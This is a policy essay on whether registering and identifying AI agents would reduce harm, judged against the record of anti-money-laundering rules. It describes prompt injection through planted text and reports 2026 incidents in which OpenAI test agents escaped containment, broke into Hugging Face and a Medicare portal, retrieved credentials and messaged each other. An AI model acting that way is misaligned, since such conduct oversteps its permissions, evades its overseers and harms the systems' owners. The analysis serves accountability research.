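# Would registering and identifying AI agents reduce harm? Judging the proposals by the record of anti-money-laundering rules

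## What it means to register an AI agent, and why bank identity checks are the usual comparison

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as buying things, writing to people or running code. Registering an agent means entering it, or the company or person behind it, in a list kept by an authority or a private body. The list is meant to let an investigator trace an agent that defrauds somebody or makes an expensive mistake to a person or firm that has to answer for it. Estonia, the United States and China each have some version of the idea under discussion or in use. Supporters usually compare it to the rules for banks, which in most countries must establish who a customer is before handling the customer's money.

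### Who is who when an agent buys a plane ticket

Suppose a traveller tells a shopping agent to buy a return flight to Lisbon for no more than €300. The traveller is the user, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The provider is the company that builds the agent or offers it as a service. The operator is whoever runs this particular agent and can stop it. Often this is the provider, running the agent on its own servers. But if a travel firm licenses the agent and runs it under its own brand, the travel firm is the operator. A traveller who downloads a free model and runs it on a laptop is both user and operator. The airline's website, the card network and the traveller's bank are potential gatekeepers, because any of them could block the agent.

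The terms for the parties involved are not settled. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, call the companies "developer" and "deployer". Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, uses the legal term "principal" for the user. These choices matter once a law puts a duty on somebody, because the "deployer" of the Lisbon agent could mean a company with a compliance department or a person with a laptop.

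The word "agent" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either the product that a provider sells or one running copy of it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) chose the running copy, which they call an instance. An instance corresponds roughly to a single chat session. If the Lisbon agent starts five copies of itself to compare fares on five websites, there is still one product but six instances. Engineers have not settled which to identify. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes them still working through the distinction at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

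### Five things that proposals run together

A proposal to "register and identify" agents may include one or more of registration, identifiers, authentication, delegation, and monitoring, each of which can exist without the others.

To register an agent, a provider or operator files some details for a list before the agent is used. This can be done without identifying anyone. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, gives an example from the Model Context Protocol, a leading standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. To make connecting easy, the protocol relied on a method that lets any piece of software register with a server and get credentials immediately. Where the registration page is open to the public, nobody checks who is registering. South writes that this results in a large number of registered but anonymous clients, with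 no link to a developer, an organisation or anyone else accountable.

An identifier is a code that distinguishes one agent, or one running copy, from others. In their paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues treat an ID as an identifier together with "attributes", such as the name of the company running the agent, its safety certificates or its past incidents. One of their models is an aircraft's tail number, which lets a regulator look up the aircraft's maintenance and incident history. The comparison is limited because people can check an aircraft against its records when it lands, while a line of text in a web request is trivial to copy.

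An identifier therefore needs authentication, which is proof that whoever presents it is entitled to it, usually by a cryptographic signature. Chan and colleagues list the attacks authentication must withstand: someone alters the ID on its way to the airline, forges an ID in a trusted company's name, or attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. Existing encryption and signature standards largely protect against all of these, but they don't give the airline a reason to trust whoever issued the ID, which Chan and colleagues also list as a condition.

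Delegation is a user's checkable grant of limited authority to an agent, such as permission to buy one return ticket to Lisbon, for up to €300, until Friday. Identifying the agent is no substitute for this grant. "Knowing which software is making a request tells me remarkably little," Flanagan writes, about whether to allow the request. A service can also confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted it. Much of what delegation requires is still missing in practice. South reports that services often log an agent's action exactly as they would the user's own click, so nobody can tell afterwards which of them acted.

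Monitoring means watching what the agent does. Chan and colleagues divide it into real-time monitoring, which can stop a purchase as it happens and needs no stored records, and activity logs, which help people work out later what went wrong.

If the Lisbon agent misbehaves and buys a €900 business-class seat, its valid registration, unique identifier and valid signature won't prevent the purchase. Checking the purchase against the user's instructions would prevent it, and so would a €300 limit on the card, even if the airline didn't know that software was doing the buying. Loosemore emphasizes spending caps, fresh confirmation from the user and ways to undo a purchase, because some agents work inside the user's own browser and look to the airline just like the customer.

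Identification provides someone to pursue after an agent causes harm. It also lets an authority or a provider revoke an agent's registration or permission to act, so that services stop accepting it. This works only if the services check that the registration or permission is still valid.

### From "visibility" to "know your agent"

Much of the current thinking goes back to two 2024 papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. *Visibility into AI Agents*, published in January, starts from the problem that governments and the public do not know where, why, how and by whom agents are used. In one of its scenarios, a regulator hears from several people that an agent is running financial scams. The scam transactions carry an identifier, which the regulator matches to a record of who deployed the agent. The deployer then investigates or shuts the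 agent down.

The scenario depends on the deployer's cooperation. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people can download a model and run an agent on their own hardware, and that a malicious person might do so to avoid a regulator's notice.

*IDs for AI Systems* followed in June and proposed an ID for each running copy of an AI system. Its recommendations are milder than much of the later work that builds on them. Chan and colleagues ask for "limited experimentation", mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact real people. Companies that connect agents to financial services could slow down agents without an ID, but services should still let those agents in.

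The phrase "Know Your Agent" (KYA) came a little later. According to RNWY, a company that blogs about agent identity, Tomer Jordi Chaffer of McGill University proposed it in a February 2025 paper to extend banks' "know your customer" (KYC) duty to autonomous software. By 2026 the phrase had spread. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry standards group, announced that it had given the name "Know Your Agent Operating System" to a technical specification that a company donated to it in March. By October, a column in The Straits Times, *‘Know Your Agent’ will be the new rule of the AI age* (2026), treated KYA as the successor to KYC.

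People use "know your agent" to mean different things, so a politician or vendor who promises it says little about what would be checked. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), it covers who the agent is, whom it acts for and what authority it has. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) breaks it into five checks, including what the agent can technically do and who can pause it or reverse its actions. Loosemore's version includes the spending caps.

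There is little evidence that registering or identifying AI agents works. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), a review of research with an advisory panel from 30 countries, covered verifiable digital identities for agents, identifiers for individual running copies, and systems in which users set permissions and keep logs. It found that all of these were at an early stage and that nobody could yet tell whether they would work in wide use. Cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering were open problems. In August 2026 a US intelligence official, Doug Cossa, called for digital IDs for agents and acknowledged that the government had no unified system for establishing their identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Work on payments is the most advanced,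 but Loosemore concludes only that early schemes there show the approach can work, and doubts whether it will extend to benefits, health or housing.

With so little to go on from agents themselves, the record of the banks is the obvious place to look.

### How the bank rules work

KYC is one part of the anti-money-laundering (AML) rules. When a small import company wants to open an account, the bank first identifies it from its registration papers and the passports of the people who will sign for it. Then the bank looks for the beneficial owner, the human being who actually owns or controls the company, because otherwise a criminal could hide behind a company. Once the account is open, the bank monitors payments for anything that does not fit the company's stated business. If something looks wrong, the bank files a suspicious activity report with a government unit, and generally may not tell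 the customer. A bank that neglects these duties faces fines and, in serious cases, the loss of its licence.

The penalties are what hold the arrangement together. Governments cannot inspect every payment, so they make the banks do it, and the banks do it because failing is expensive. (How much crime this has prevented is a separate and much less comfortable question.)

The common standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989. Its 40 Recommendations go well beyond customer checks. They include making money laundering a crime and giving authorities the power to confiscate criminal assets, according to the Financial Stability Board's summary (FSB 2012). More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the Recommendations. FATF, which describes itself as "a standards setter and assessment body," cannot investigate anyone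 or seize money.

It assesses countries by peer review, in which experts from other countries spend up to 18 months on a "mutual evaluation". Each country receives two sets of ratings:

- **Technical compliance** asks whether the country has the laws that each of the 40 Recommendations requires. There are four grades, from compliant to non-compliant.
- **Effectiveness** asks whether the system delivers on 11 outcomes, with ratings from low to high. The burden of proof is on the country.

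According to FATF, the current round began in 2024 and runs on a six-year cycle, while earlier rounds took ten years on average. Countries with serious gaps get closer follow-up, and the worst cases go on public lists. These lists have consequences because banks in other countries read them. When FATF updated them in October 2026, leaving Iran, North Korea and Burma in the most serious category, the US Treasury's financial crime unit told American institutions to take the changes into account in their own checks, as reported in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

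Rich countries do badly too. In 2026, FATF rated the United States "Low" on the transparency of company ownership and put it in enhanced follow-up (Pycraft, 2026, *FATF US evaluation 2026*).

FATF used to concentrate on whether countries had the right laws. It changed its emphasis because, as its *Mutual Evaluations* puts it, "having the laws in the books is not enough". A government could easily make the same mistake with agents by counting the entries in a register without checking whether anyone uses them to stop or trace anything.

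### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

Registering AI agents resembles bank identity checks because in both cases the state cannot watch every actor, so it relies on intermediaries that strangers have to go through. For money these are banks, and for agents they are airlines, platforms or card networks. The aim is also similar. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call tying each AI action to a human "thin" identification and compare it directly to know-your-customer (KYC) rules. They also expect people to hide behind agents that start other agents, as criminals hide behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries. Even innocent users have a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace, because they risk liability for what their agents do.

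An AI agent's identity is less stable than a bank customer's. Arbel and colleagues write that AIs can "copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will," and they reckon that starting a new copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. In their example, set in 2030, a household agent asked to speed up the internet connection starts 17 copies of itself and brings in some cheap open-source models. Three months later the FBI visits because something in the swarm used a defence contractor's network. By then the cheap models no longer exist, and nobody will claim the version of the agent recorded in the log.

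An agent can also change while its identifier stays the same. If the operator swaps the agent's underlying model, rewrites its instructions or gives it new tools, a certificate issued last month no longer describes the agent that is running. Large sums of money also tend to need a bank eventually, whereas an agent can often operate through an ordinary web browser.

A register could avoid the problem of copying by listing providers and operators instead of copies, because people and firms cannot be duplicated as software can. This is probably the best argument for registering operators ahead of agents, but two difficulties remain. Somebody still has to prove that a given copy belongs to a given operator, which requires authentication and services that insist on it. The listed operator may also be a shell company, which is the problem that beneficial-ownership rules exist to solve.

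Arbel and colleagues raise a further objection that registering human owners cannot resolve. Even an identifiable, careful owner may be unable to predict what an agent will do, so punishing the owner prevents little. They propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, that would hold assets a court could take. Without endorsing that proposal, one can still accept that identifying the owner does not by itself prevent harm.

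A proposal can be judged by what happens when the Lisbon agent arrives at the airline's website with no registration, a false one or a cancelled one. The design gives some control over the agent if the airline must refuse it, or if the registry entry leads quickly to a person who can stop the agent and pay for the damage; otherwise it only produces records.

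## First step: name the harm and trace how identification would reduce it

Being able to identify an agent can reduce harm in five ways. Services can exclude bad actors. Expecting to be found may deter people from causing harm. Investigators can trace an agent after the event, somebody can stop it while it is still running, and victims can claim compensation from a known person or firm. How much each one helps depends on who is at fault. With the Lisbon agent, that could be an honest operator, a criminal operator, an outsider who hijacks the agent, or a developer that has lost control of its own software.

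### Who is at fault

In an honest mistake, the operator means well but the agent misreads its instructions or exceeds its authority, as when it bought the €900 seat. The American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than expected. Excluding bad actors doesn't prevent such mistakes, because this operator would pass any check. Deterrence helps a little, since a firm that expects complaints to reach it will probably test its agent more carefully. The traveller doesn't need to trace an agent that he or she chose, but a hotel that receives 400 booking requests overnight might, because it can't tell whose agent is malfunctioning. If a registry entry gives the hotel a number to call, an operator who means well will switch the agent off. Compensation is realistic too, because the operator can be identified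 and usually has some money, though the law has to settle who owes what.

An outsider can hijack an agent by planting text where the agent will read it. A hotel review, for example, might contain an instruction to send the traveller's passport number to a certain address. This attack, called prompt injection, works because language models sometimes fail to distinguish a user's instructions from other text. The hijacked agent keeps its valid registration and genuine signature, so the record leads only to the operator, who is also a victim. The author of the planted text appears in no register, so exclusion and deterrence do little. Identification is still quite useful for stopping the agent, because an operator who hears about the problem can halt it and search its logs for the page containing the planted text. It may be better to contact the provider, since the same text may have hijacked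 thousands of its agents working for other operators.

Many people who call for registration have crime in mind, and in principle all five routes apply to it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest tagging an agent's internet phone calls with the identity of whoever controls it, to make scammers more accountable. The name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action. They also point out that anonymity lets one person pose as many, for example to swing an online vote. But a scammer can stay off the register or sign up under a stolen name. A scammer turned away by one service may also move to another that doesn't check, a familiar problem in finance and telephony. Even when the police find the criminal, there may be no money left for the victims.

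In loss of control, an agent does things that nobody told it to do and that its developer would have stopped if it had noticed. The developer may well be a famous company that is properly registered, so exclusion would not help. An agent evading its restrictions may also use somebody else's login instead of its own identifier. Deterrence could still work on the company, because it would have more reason to contain its agents if outsiders could reliably trace escaped ones back to it. Once the company knows about an escape, it can also stop every copy it runs, and it can probably afford to pay for the damage.

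Other tools could also reduce these harms. Chan and colleagues discuss "oversight layers", which let a person intervene in what an agent does, and "rollbacks", which undo its actions. They consider these the most useful tools against misuse and misalignment (when an agent pursues something its developer did not intend). Unlike agent IDs, both can benefit a company even when hardly anyone else has adopted them.

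### The chain as a formula

Tracing and stopping an agent requires several things to go right in a row, so the chances multiply:

harm avoided = the sum, over all kinds of harm, of S × C × R × T × E × (1 − D)

- S is the share of all agent harm that this kind accounts for.
- C is the share of it that comes from agents the register covers.
- R is the chance that the record leads to a reachable person.
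- T is the chance that someone then acts in time.
- E is the effect of acting, as a share of the harm that it prevents or undoes.
- D is displacement, the share of the prevented harm that turns up somewhere else.

Each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. For example, T is the chance of timely action in cases where the record led to someone.

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has good measurements of these quantities for AI agents.

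| Kind of harm | S | C | R | T | E | D | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes | 40% | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 6.8% |
| Hijacking | 30% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.2% |
| Crime | 30% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Total | 100% | | | | | | 10.2% |

For honest mistakes, the register avoids 0.40 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6.8% of all harm. No factor in that row looks bad, but multiplied together they mean the register avoids only about a sixth of the harm that honest mistakes cause. Across all causes, it avoids about €102 of every €1,000 of harm, of which roughly €1 comes from stopping criminals.

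The next table takes one factor at a time and makes it perfect for every kind of harm, leaving the others alone.

| Improvement | Total harm avoided |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2% |
| No displacement | 10.3% |
| The record always leads to a reachable person | 11.0% |
| The register covers every agent | 12.8% |
| Someone always acts in time | 20.5% |
| Acting always prevents all of the harm | 28.1% |

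The amount of harm avoided depends most on the effect of acting, then on timeliness. This is partly because coverage and reachability start out high for mistakes and hijacking, which leaves little to gain. But the order is the same for small improvements. Adding 0.1 to the effect of acting in every row avoids another 2.8% of all harm, compared with 2.1% for timeliness and 1.3% for coverage. Refunds, spending caps, rollbacks and an emergency contact who answers at night improve the two strongest factors, but a fuller or more accurate register does not.

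Someone who thinks that crime is the main problem should expect less from the register. If crime made up 60% of the harm, and mistakes and hijacking 20% each, the total harm avoided would drop to 5.8%. With the original shares, raising the coverage of criminals' agents from 0.1 to 0.9 would, on its own, still avoid only 1% of all harm. Getting to 5% would take several improvements at once, for example coverage and reachability of 0.9, timely action in 60% of cases and displacement of 0.3. Criminals will not register voluntarily, so services would have to turn unregistered agents away to reach that coverage.

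The formula is a simplification that fits some of the five routes better than others. When a service automatically refuses an unregistered agent, nobody has to look up a record or reach a person, so R and T are effectively 1. Deterrence reduces harm before there is anything to trace. The formula leaves out compensation because it moves a loss from the victim to someone else without removing it, though the prospect of paying may make operators more careful.

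Loss of control has no row in the example. If it made up a fifth of all harm and the register covered none of it, the total would fall from 10.2% to about 8%. Two incidents from 2026 suggest that the assumption of zero coverage is roughly right.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software. It ran them in closed environments with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to their test, and no human had told them to do it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and counted about 700 agents in the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

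Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system and wrote that it did not know which model was behind it. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe.

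OpenAI's technical report explains how the two companies made the connection. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity on its own network led OpenAI to investigate. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on July 21.

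An identifier would not have kept the agents out. They got in partly by using genuine credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and they sent some of their traffic through other people's services. Any identifier that OpenAI had given its test agents would have had to stay attached to their activity through both steps, and the agents had no reason to present it.

Suppose it had survived anyway, and Hugging Face had called OpenAI as soon as it found the intrusion. Hugging Face would have benefited modestly, since it was already containing the attack. OpenAI would probably have gained more. Between July 13 and July 19, its agents were also attacking its own internal network and ended up with full administrator access to a research cluster. An early call might have prevented some of that.

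Identification might also have made no difference, because OpenAI had already received warnings about agents it knew were its own. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced the activity to the same type of cybersecurity test. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. In the formula, R was 1 and T was 0. The agents disabled an internal service on July 4. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The escape that led to Hugging Face began on July 8.

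The missing safeguards were containment and monitoring that somebody acted on. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was strengthening its containment, monitoring and access controls. It added in its technical report that the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

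On the day OpenAI came forward, Senator Mark Warner introduced a US bill that would register the providers of consumer agents, and he cited the incident. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the attack shows that the bill's registration and authentication rules are relevant. It is hard to see how, because the bill would give registered agents a separate way into online platforms, and the model that led this attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The firm is more convincing when it points to the bill's requirements for security safeguards and auditable records.

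Criminal law also looks like a weak deterrent here. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

The defenders most needed a way to identify themselves. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to an open model on their own machines. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity work.

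A smaller incident is closer to what supporters of registration have in mind. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's agents began writing to a German wiki on May 24. A moderator noticed in June and started deleting the pages, and backup pages appeared in response. On June 21 visitors from OpenAI's network began browsing the site, and the editing stopped the next day. An identifier with a contact address would have given the moderator someone to complain to, perhaps weeks earlier. The complaint might not have worked, because OpenAI says it was then treating this sort of behaviour as a research question rather than a security problem.

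### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an experimental OpenAI model was researching how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an article on a site that tracks incidents with AI agents. The model had trouble finding the figures, and in the early hours of June 19, Australian time, it gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregate statistics and the agent had not reached any individual's medical records. He was much more critical of how long OpenAI had taken to report the breach.

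Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the delay, drawn from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. OpenAI told the Australians on September 10, in an email to an inbox where the public can report security problems. It therefore took up to 54 days to notice the incident and at least another 29 days to tell the victim.

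It is hard to find a point at which an identifier would have changed much. The portal admitted guests without an account, so the agent did not have to pass an identity check. Journalists at The Record, whose findings Bot Mutiny summarises, suggested that the agent may simply have followed the site's own code to a guest entrance, but in OpenAI's later account the model ran commands and retrieved credentials. An identifier in the portal's logs could have helped someone looking for an intruder, but Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned of the intruder from OpenAI's email.

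By August 12 at the latest, OpenAI knew whose agent it was and which system it had entered. A duty to notify within, say, three days of discovery would have cut the 29 days to three. Only closer monitoring of OpenAI's own test runs could have shortened the earlier 54 days.

The victim's contact details were the ones that mattered, and a duty to notify needs someone on the receiving end whose job is to answer. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours because staff checked the inbox once a day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, and Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22.

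The Australian government has also concentrated on reporting. Its review of the incident, the prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, has sections on reporting obligations, criminal offences and information sharing between agencies, but none on registering or identifying agents. One of its 18 recommendations is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). The government accepted all 18 in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that this did not create a reporting duty or set a date for one. The government does plan legislation to make developers of the most advanced models report incidents rapidly, according to Telecompaper's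 *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*.

Such a law will have to define what counts as an incident and what a notice must contain. OpenAI has said that the industry does "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI's email to Services Australia reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the time of its public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company was listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI's agents had also tried and failed to get past access controls at a second agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI did not tell that agency until September 24. It explained that the activity had not met its disclosure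 thresholds, but did not say what those thresholds are.

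## What anti-money-laundering rules have done to crime

Banks have checked identities under international rules for more than thirty years, but nobody knows whether this reduces crime. The most often quoted figures measure how much criminal money the authorities seize, which is very little. A few economists have tried a better test by comparing countries or towns before and after enforcement became stricter. They found that criminals react to the rules, but they did not find that crime fell.

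### Less than 1% of the money

The usual measure is the interdiction rate, the share of criminal money that authorities seize or confiscate. In 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime put the worldwide rate at about 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in 2016 that European authorities confiscated 1.1% of estimated criminal profits from 2010 to 2014. Ronald Pol, a longstanding critic of the rules, cites both figures in an article for interest.co.nz, a New Zealand news site. His own method, described in ACC Docket's *“Almost Completely Ineffective” Money Laundering Regulations*, compares governments' estimates of criminal proceeds with police data on the amounts recovered.

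Pol's best-known calculation covers the whole world. In *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020), he estimated that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on a popular economics blog, brought the numbers to a wider audience. The arithmetic is short:

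- $3 billion ÷ $3,000 billion = 0.1%
- $300 billion ÷ $3 billion = 100

So authorities recover $1 of every $1,000, and businesses spend $100 for each dollar recovered. (Pol's summary has "less than 0.1 percent" and "more than a hundred times", so he has evidently rounded.)

The $3 trillion figure is the least reliable of these numbers. According to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026), Anna Popik-Mazur of the University of Warsaw surveyed the methods for estimating laundering and found no generally accepted one. Successful laundering leaves little evidence to measure. The same article gives a UN range of $800 billion to $2 trillion laundered each year. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) cites an industry coalition's estimate of $3.6 trillion in criminal proceeds, of which $2.7 trillion is laundered.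 It traces another popular figure, 2–5% of world GDP, to a 1998 speech by the head of the International Monetary Fund.

There is some doubt about the $3 billion too. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, a review of the American system by a law professor and an economist, report that criminal investigators at the US tax agency seized $7.7 billion over three years in cases with a related bank filing. That is about $2.6 billion a year from one agency in one country, nearly as much as Pol's total for the world. But the same cases produced only $225 million in forfeitures, in which the owner loses the money for good. The numerator therefore depends heavily on whether one counts all the money seized or only the money forfeited.

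The table below recalculates the interdiction rate for several estimates of criminal money, first with Pol's $3 billion and then with twice as much.

| Criminal money per year | Rate if authorities take $3 billion | Rate if authorities take $6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.8 trillion (UN, low end, laundered money) | 0.38% | 0.75% |
| $2 trillion (UN, high end, laundered money) | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| $3 trillion (Pol) | 0.10% | 0.20% |
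| $3.6 trillion (industry coalition) | 0.08% | 0.17% |

The highest rate in the table is nine times the lowest but still below 1%. With $3 billion recovered, the rate would reach 1% only if criminals made as little as $300 billion a year. Pol warns that the data are "poorly validated" and his findings not definitive. Plausible corrections to the data would not change his broad conclusion that authorities recover very little, but they could change the specific estimate of 0.1%.

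His other result, that the rules cost a hundred times what they recover, doesn't depend on criminal proceeds. If recoveries doubled, the ratio would fall to fifty. But cost per dollar recovered is an odd test for rules that are supposed to prevent crime, because it doesn't count the crimes they prevent.

### Crimes that never happened

Even a perfectly accurate interdiction rate would not measure deterrence. Judge and Kashyap point out that a very effective system might seize little because little would be left to seize, and that a hopeless one might still seize large sums if the flow were enormous.

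Suppose two countries each start with $100 billion a year in criminal proceeds. The first deters nobody and seizes $1 billion, or 1%. The second makes laundering so risky that half of the crime stops, and it seizes $250 million of the remaining $50 billion, or 0.5%. The second country has the lower seizure rate, although it has done far more good. These numbers are invented, but we can't use the real interdiction figures to tell these two cases apart.

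These low rates make it unlikely that the fear of losing money deters criminals. If the UN estimate is right, they lose on average $2 of every $1,000 they make. Any deterrent has to come from the fear of prison, or from the trouble and expense of hiding the money.

If hiding money had become much harder, launderers should be charging more for it. Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the research in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* and found no evidence that laundering has become more difficult or expensive. They also think that much criminal money never needs laundering. In *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime*, Sharman (2025) summarises their argument that drug dealers collect cash and spend it on more drugs and everyday expenses. Pol's calculation includes this cash in its trillions, but banks could not have stopped it because it never passed through them.

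### What investigators get from the rules

Judge and Kashyap view the rules more favourably than Pol does. They consider the American system an obvious improvement on having no rules, though "falling far short of what is possible".

Their case rests largely on how investigators use the information that banks collect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies about their use of bank reports from 2015 to 2018. At every agency, most respondents had used the reports to start or assist new investigations, and 72% of all respondents had used them in existing investigations. At the tax agency, the main suspect had a related report in more than 83% of the criminal investigations that staff recommended for prosecution over three years.

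The 83% is weaker evidence than it looks, because many suspects would turn up in such a large collection of reports whether or not the filings helped anyone catch them. American institutions filed 3.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2022, and they must also report every cash transaction above $10,000. The survey is better evidence, since investigators said which reports they used, but it can't show how many of the cases would have failed without them. Judge and Kashyap's evidence supports the claim that the system makes investigators' work easier and cheaper, but not their stronger claim that there is "no doubt" it makes a difference in deterring crime.

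Banks' compliance systems also have uses that the interdiction rate doesn't count. After Russia invaded Ukraine, governments used these systems, along with other tools, to block or freeze more than $58 billion belonging to sanctioned Russians. That is about nineteen times Pol's annual total for intercepted criminal money. Whether it counts as a success for anti-money-laundering rules depends on what the rules are for, and Judge and Kashyap complain that governments have never been very clear about this.

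As evidence of the shortfall, Judge and Kashyap cite cases in which hidden money came to light in some other way. In 2016, a leak of more than 11 million documents from a Panamanian law firm led to investigations in more than eighty jurisdictions and the recovery of at least $1.36 billion in taxes and penalties. When the US tax agency offered reduced penalties to people who confessed to secret offshore accounts, more than 100,000 taxpayers came forward and paid over $11 billion. Taxpayers would have had much less to confess if the system had reliably identified account holders.

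Banks have often failed to apply the rules. When TD Bank pleaded guilty to a money laundering conspiracy in October 2024, the US Justice Department said the bank had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion in transactions over ten years. The Regulatory Review notes that the bank's programme had remained adequate on paper. Fines are supposed to prevent such failures, but *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025) reports that virtually every large American and western European bank has paid them. The research it summarises suggests that the fines either have no effect on banks' share prices or raise them.

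### What happens after FATF inspects a country

Fracassi and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to measure the rules' effect on crime itself. They used the timetable of FATF's country evaluations rather than comparing strict countries with lax ones, which would prove little because strict countries tend to be richer and differ in many other ways.

FATF sets the order in which it evaluates countries at the start of each round, largely following the order of the previous round, so the timing of a country's evaluation doesn't depend on recent changes in crime there. Evaluations also lead countries to change their rules. Countries raised their average compliance score by 0.34 to 0.44 points, on a scale from 1 to 4, in the roughly three years between an evaluation and its follow-up report, but by only 0.07 in the roughly seven years before the next evaluation.

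For each country that FATF evaluated in the round from 2014 to 2024, Fracassi and colleagues chose five countries that it was not evaluating around that time, matched on income per person, population and compliance score in the previous round. They followed all six from two years before the evaluation to four years after it. The estimated effect is the change in the evaluated country minus the change in its five matches, a method that economists call difference-in-differences. For example, if laundering cases rose by 40% in the evaluated country and by 10% in the others, the estimated effect of the evaluation would be an increase of about 30 percentage points.

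The timing is not quite as random as it should be for this method. Fracassi and colleagues write that a country's wealth does not predict when its turn comes, but in the fuller of their two regressions for this round, richer countries came later. Matching on income should remove most of that problem.

These are their main results. For drug prices and overdose deaths, the percentages compare the estimated change with the average in their data.

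| Outcome | Estimated change | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Detected money laundering cases | +31.4% | Yes |
| Fraud cases | +10.9% | Only by a lenient standard |
| Corruption cases | −8.0% | No |
| Bribery cases | +15.7% | No |
| Online fraud cases | −4.3% | No |
| Retail price of heroin | +9% | No |
| Retail price of cocaine | +2% | No |
| Overdose deaths | +5% | No |
| Cross-border trade | −3.7% | Yes |
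| Foreign direct investment | +8.1% | Yes |

They also looked at prosecutions, convictions, recorded offences and victims in human trafficking, and found no measurable change in any of them.

The 31.4% figure is a rough reading of a model that uses logarithms, and converting it exactly gives about 37%. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 75%, so the rise is probably real but could be small or very large.

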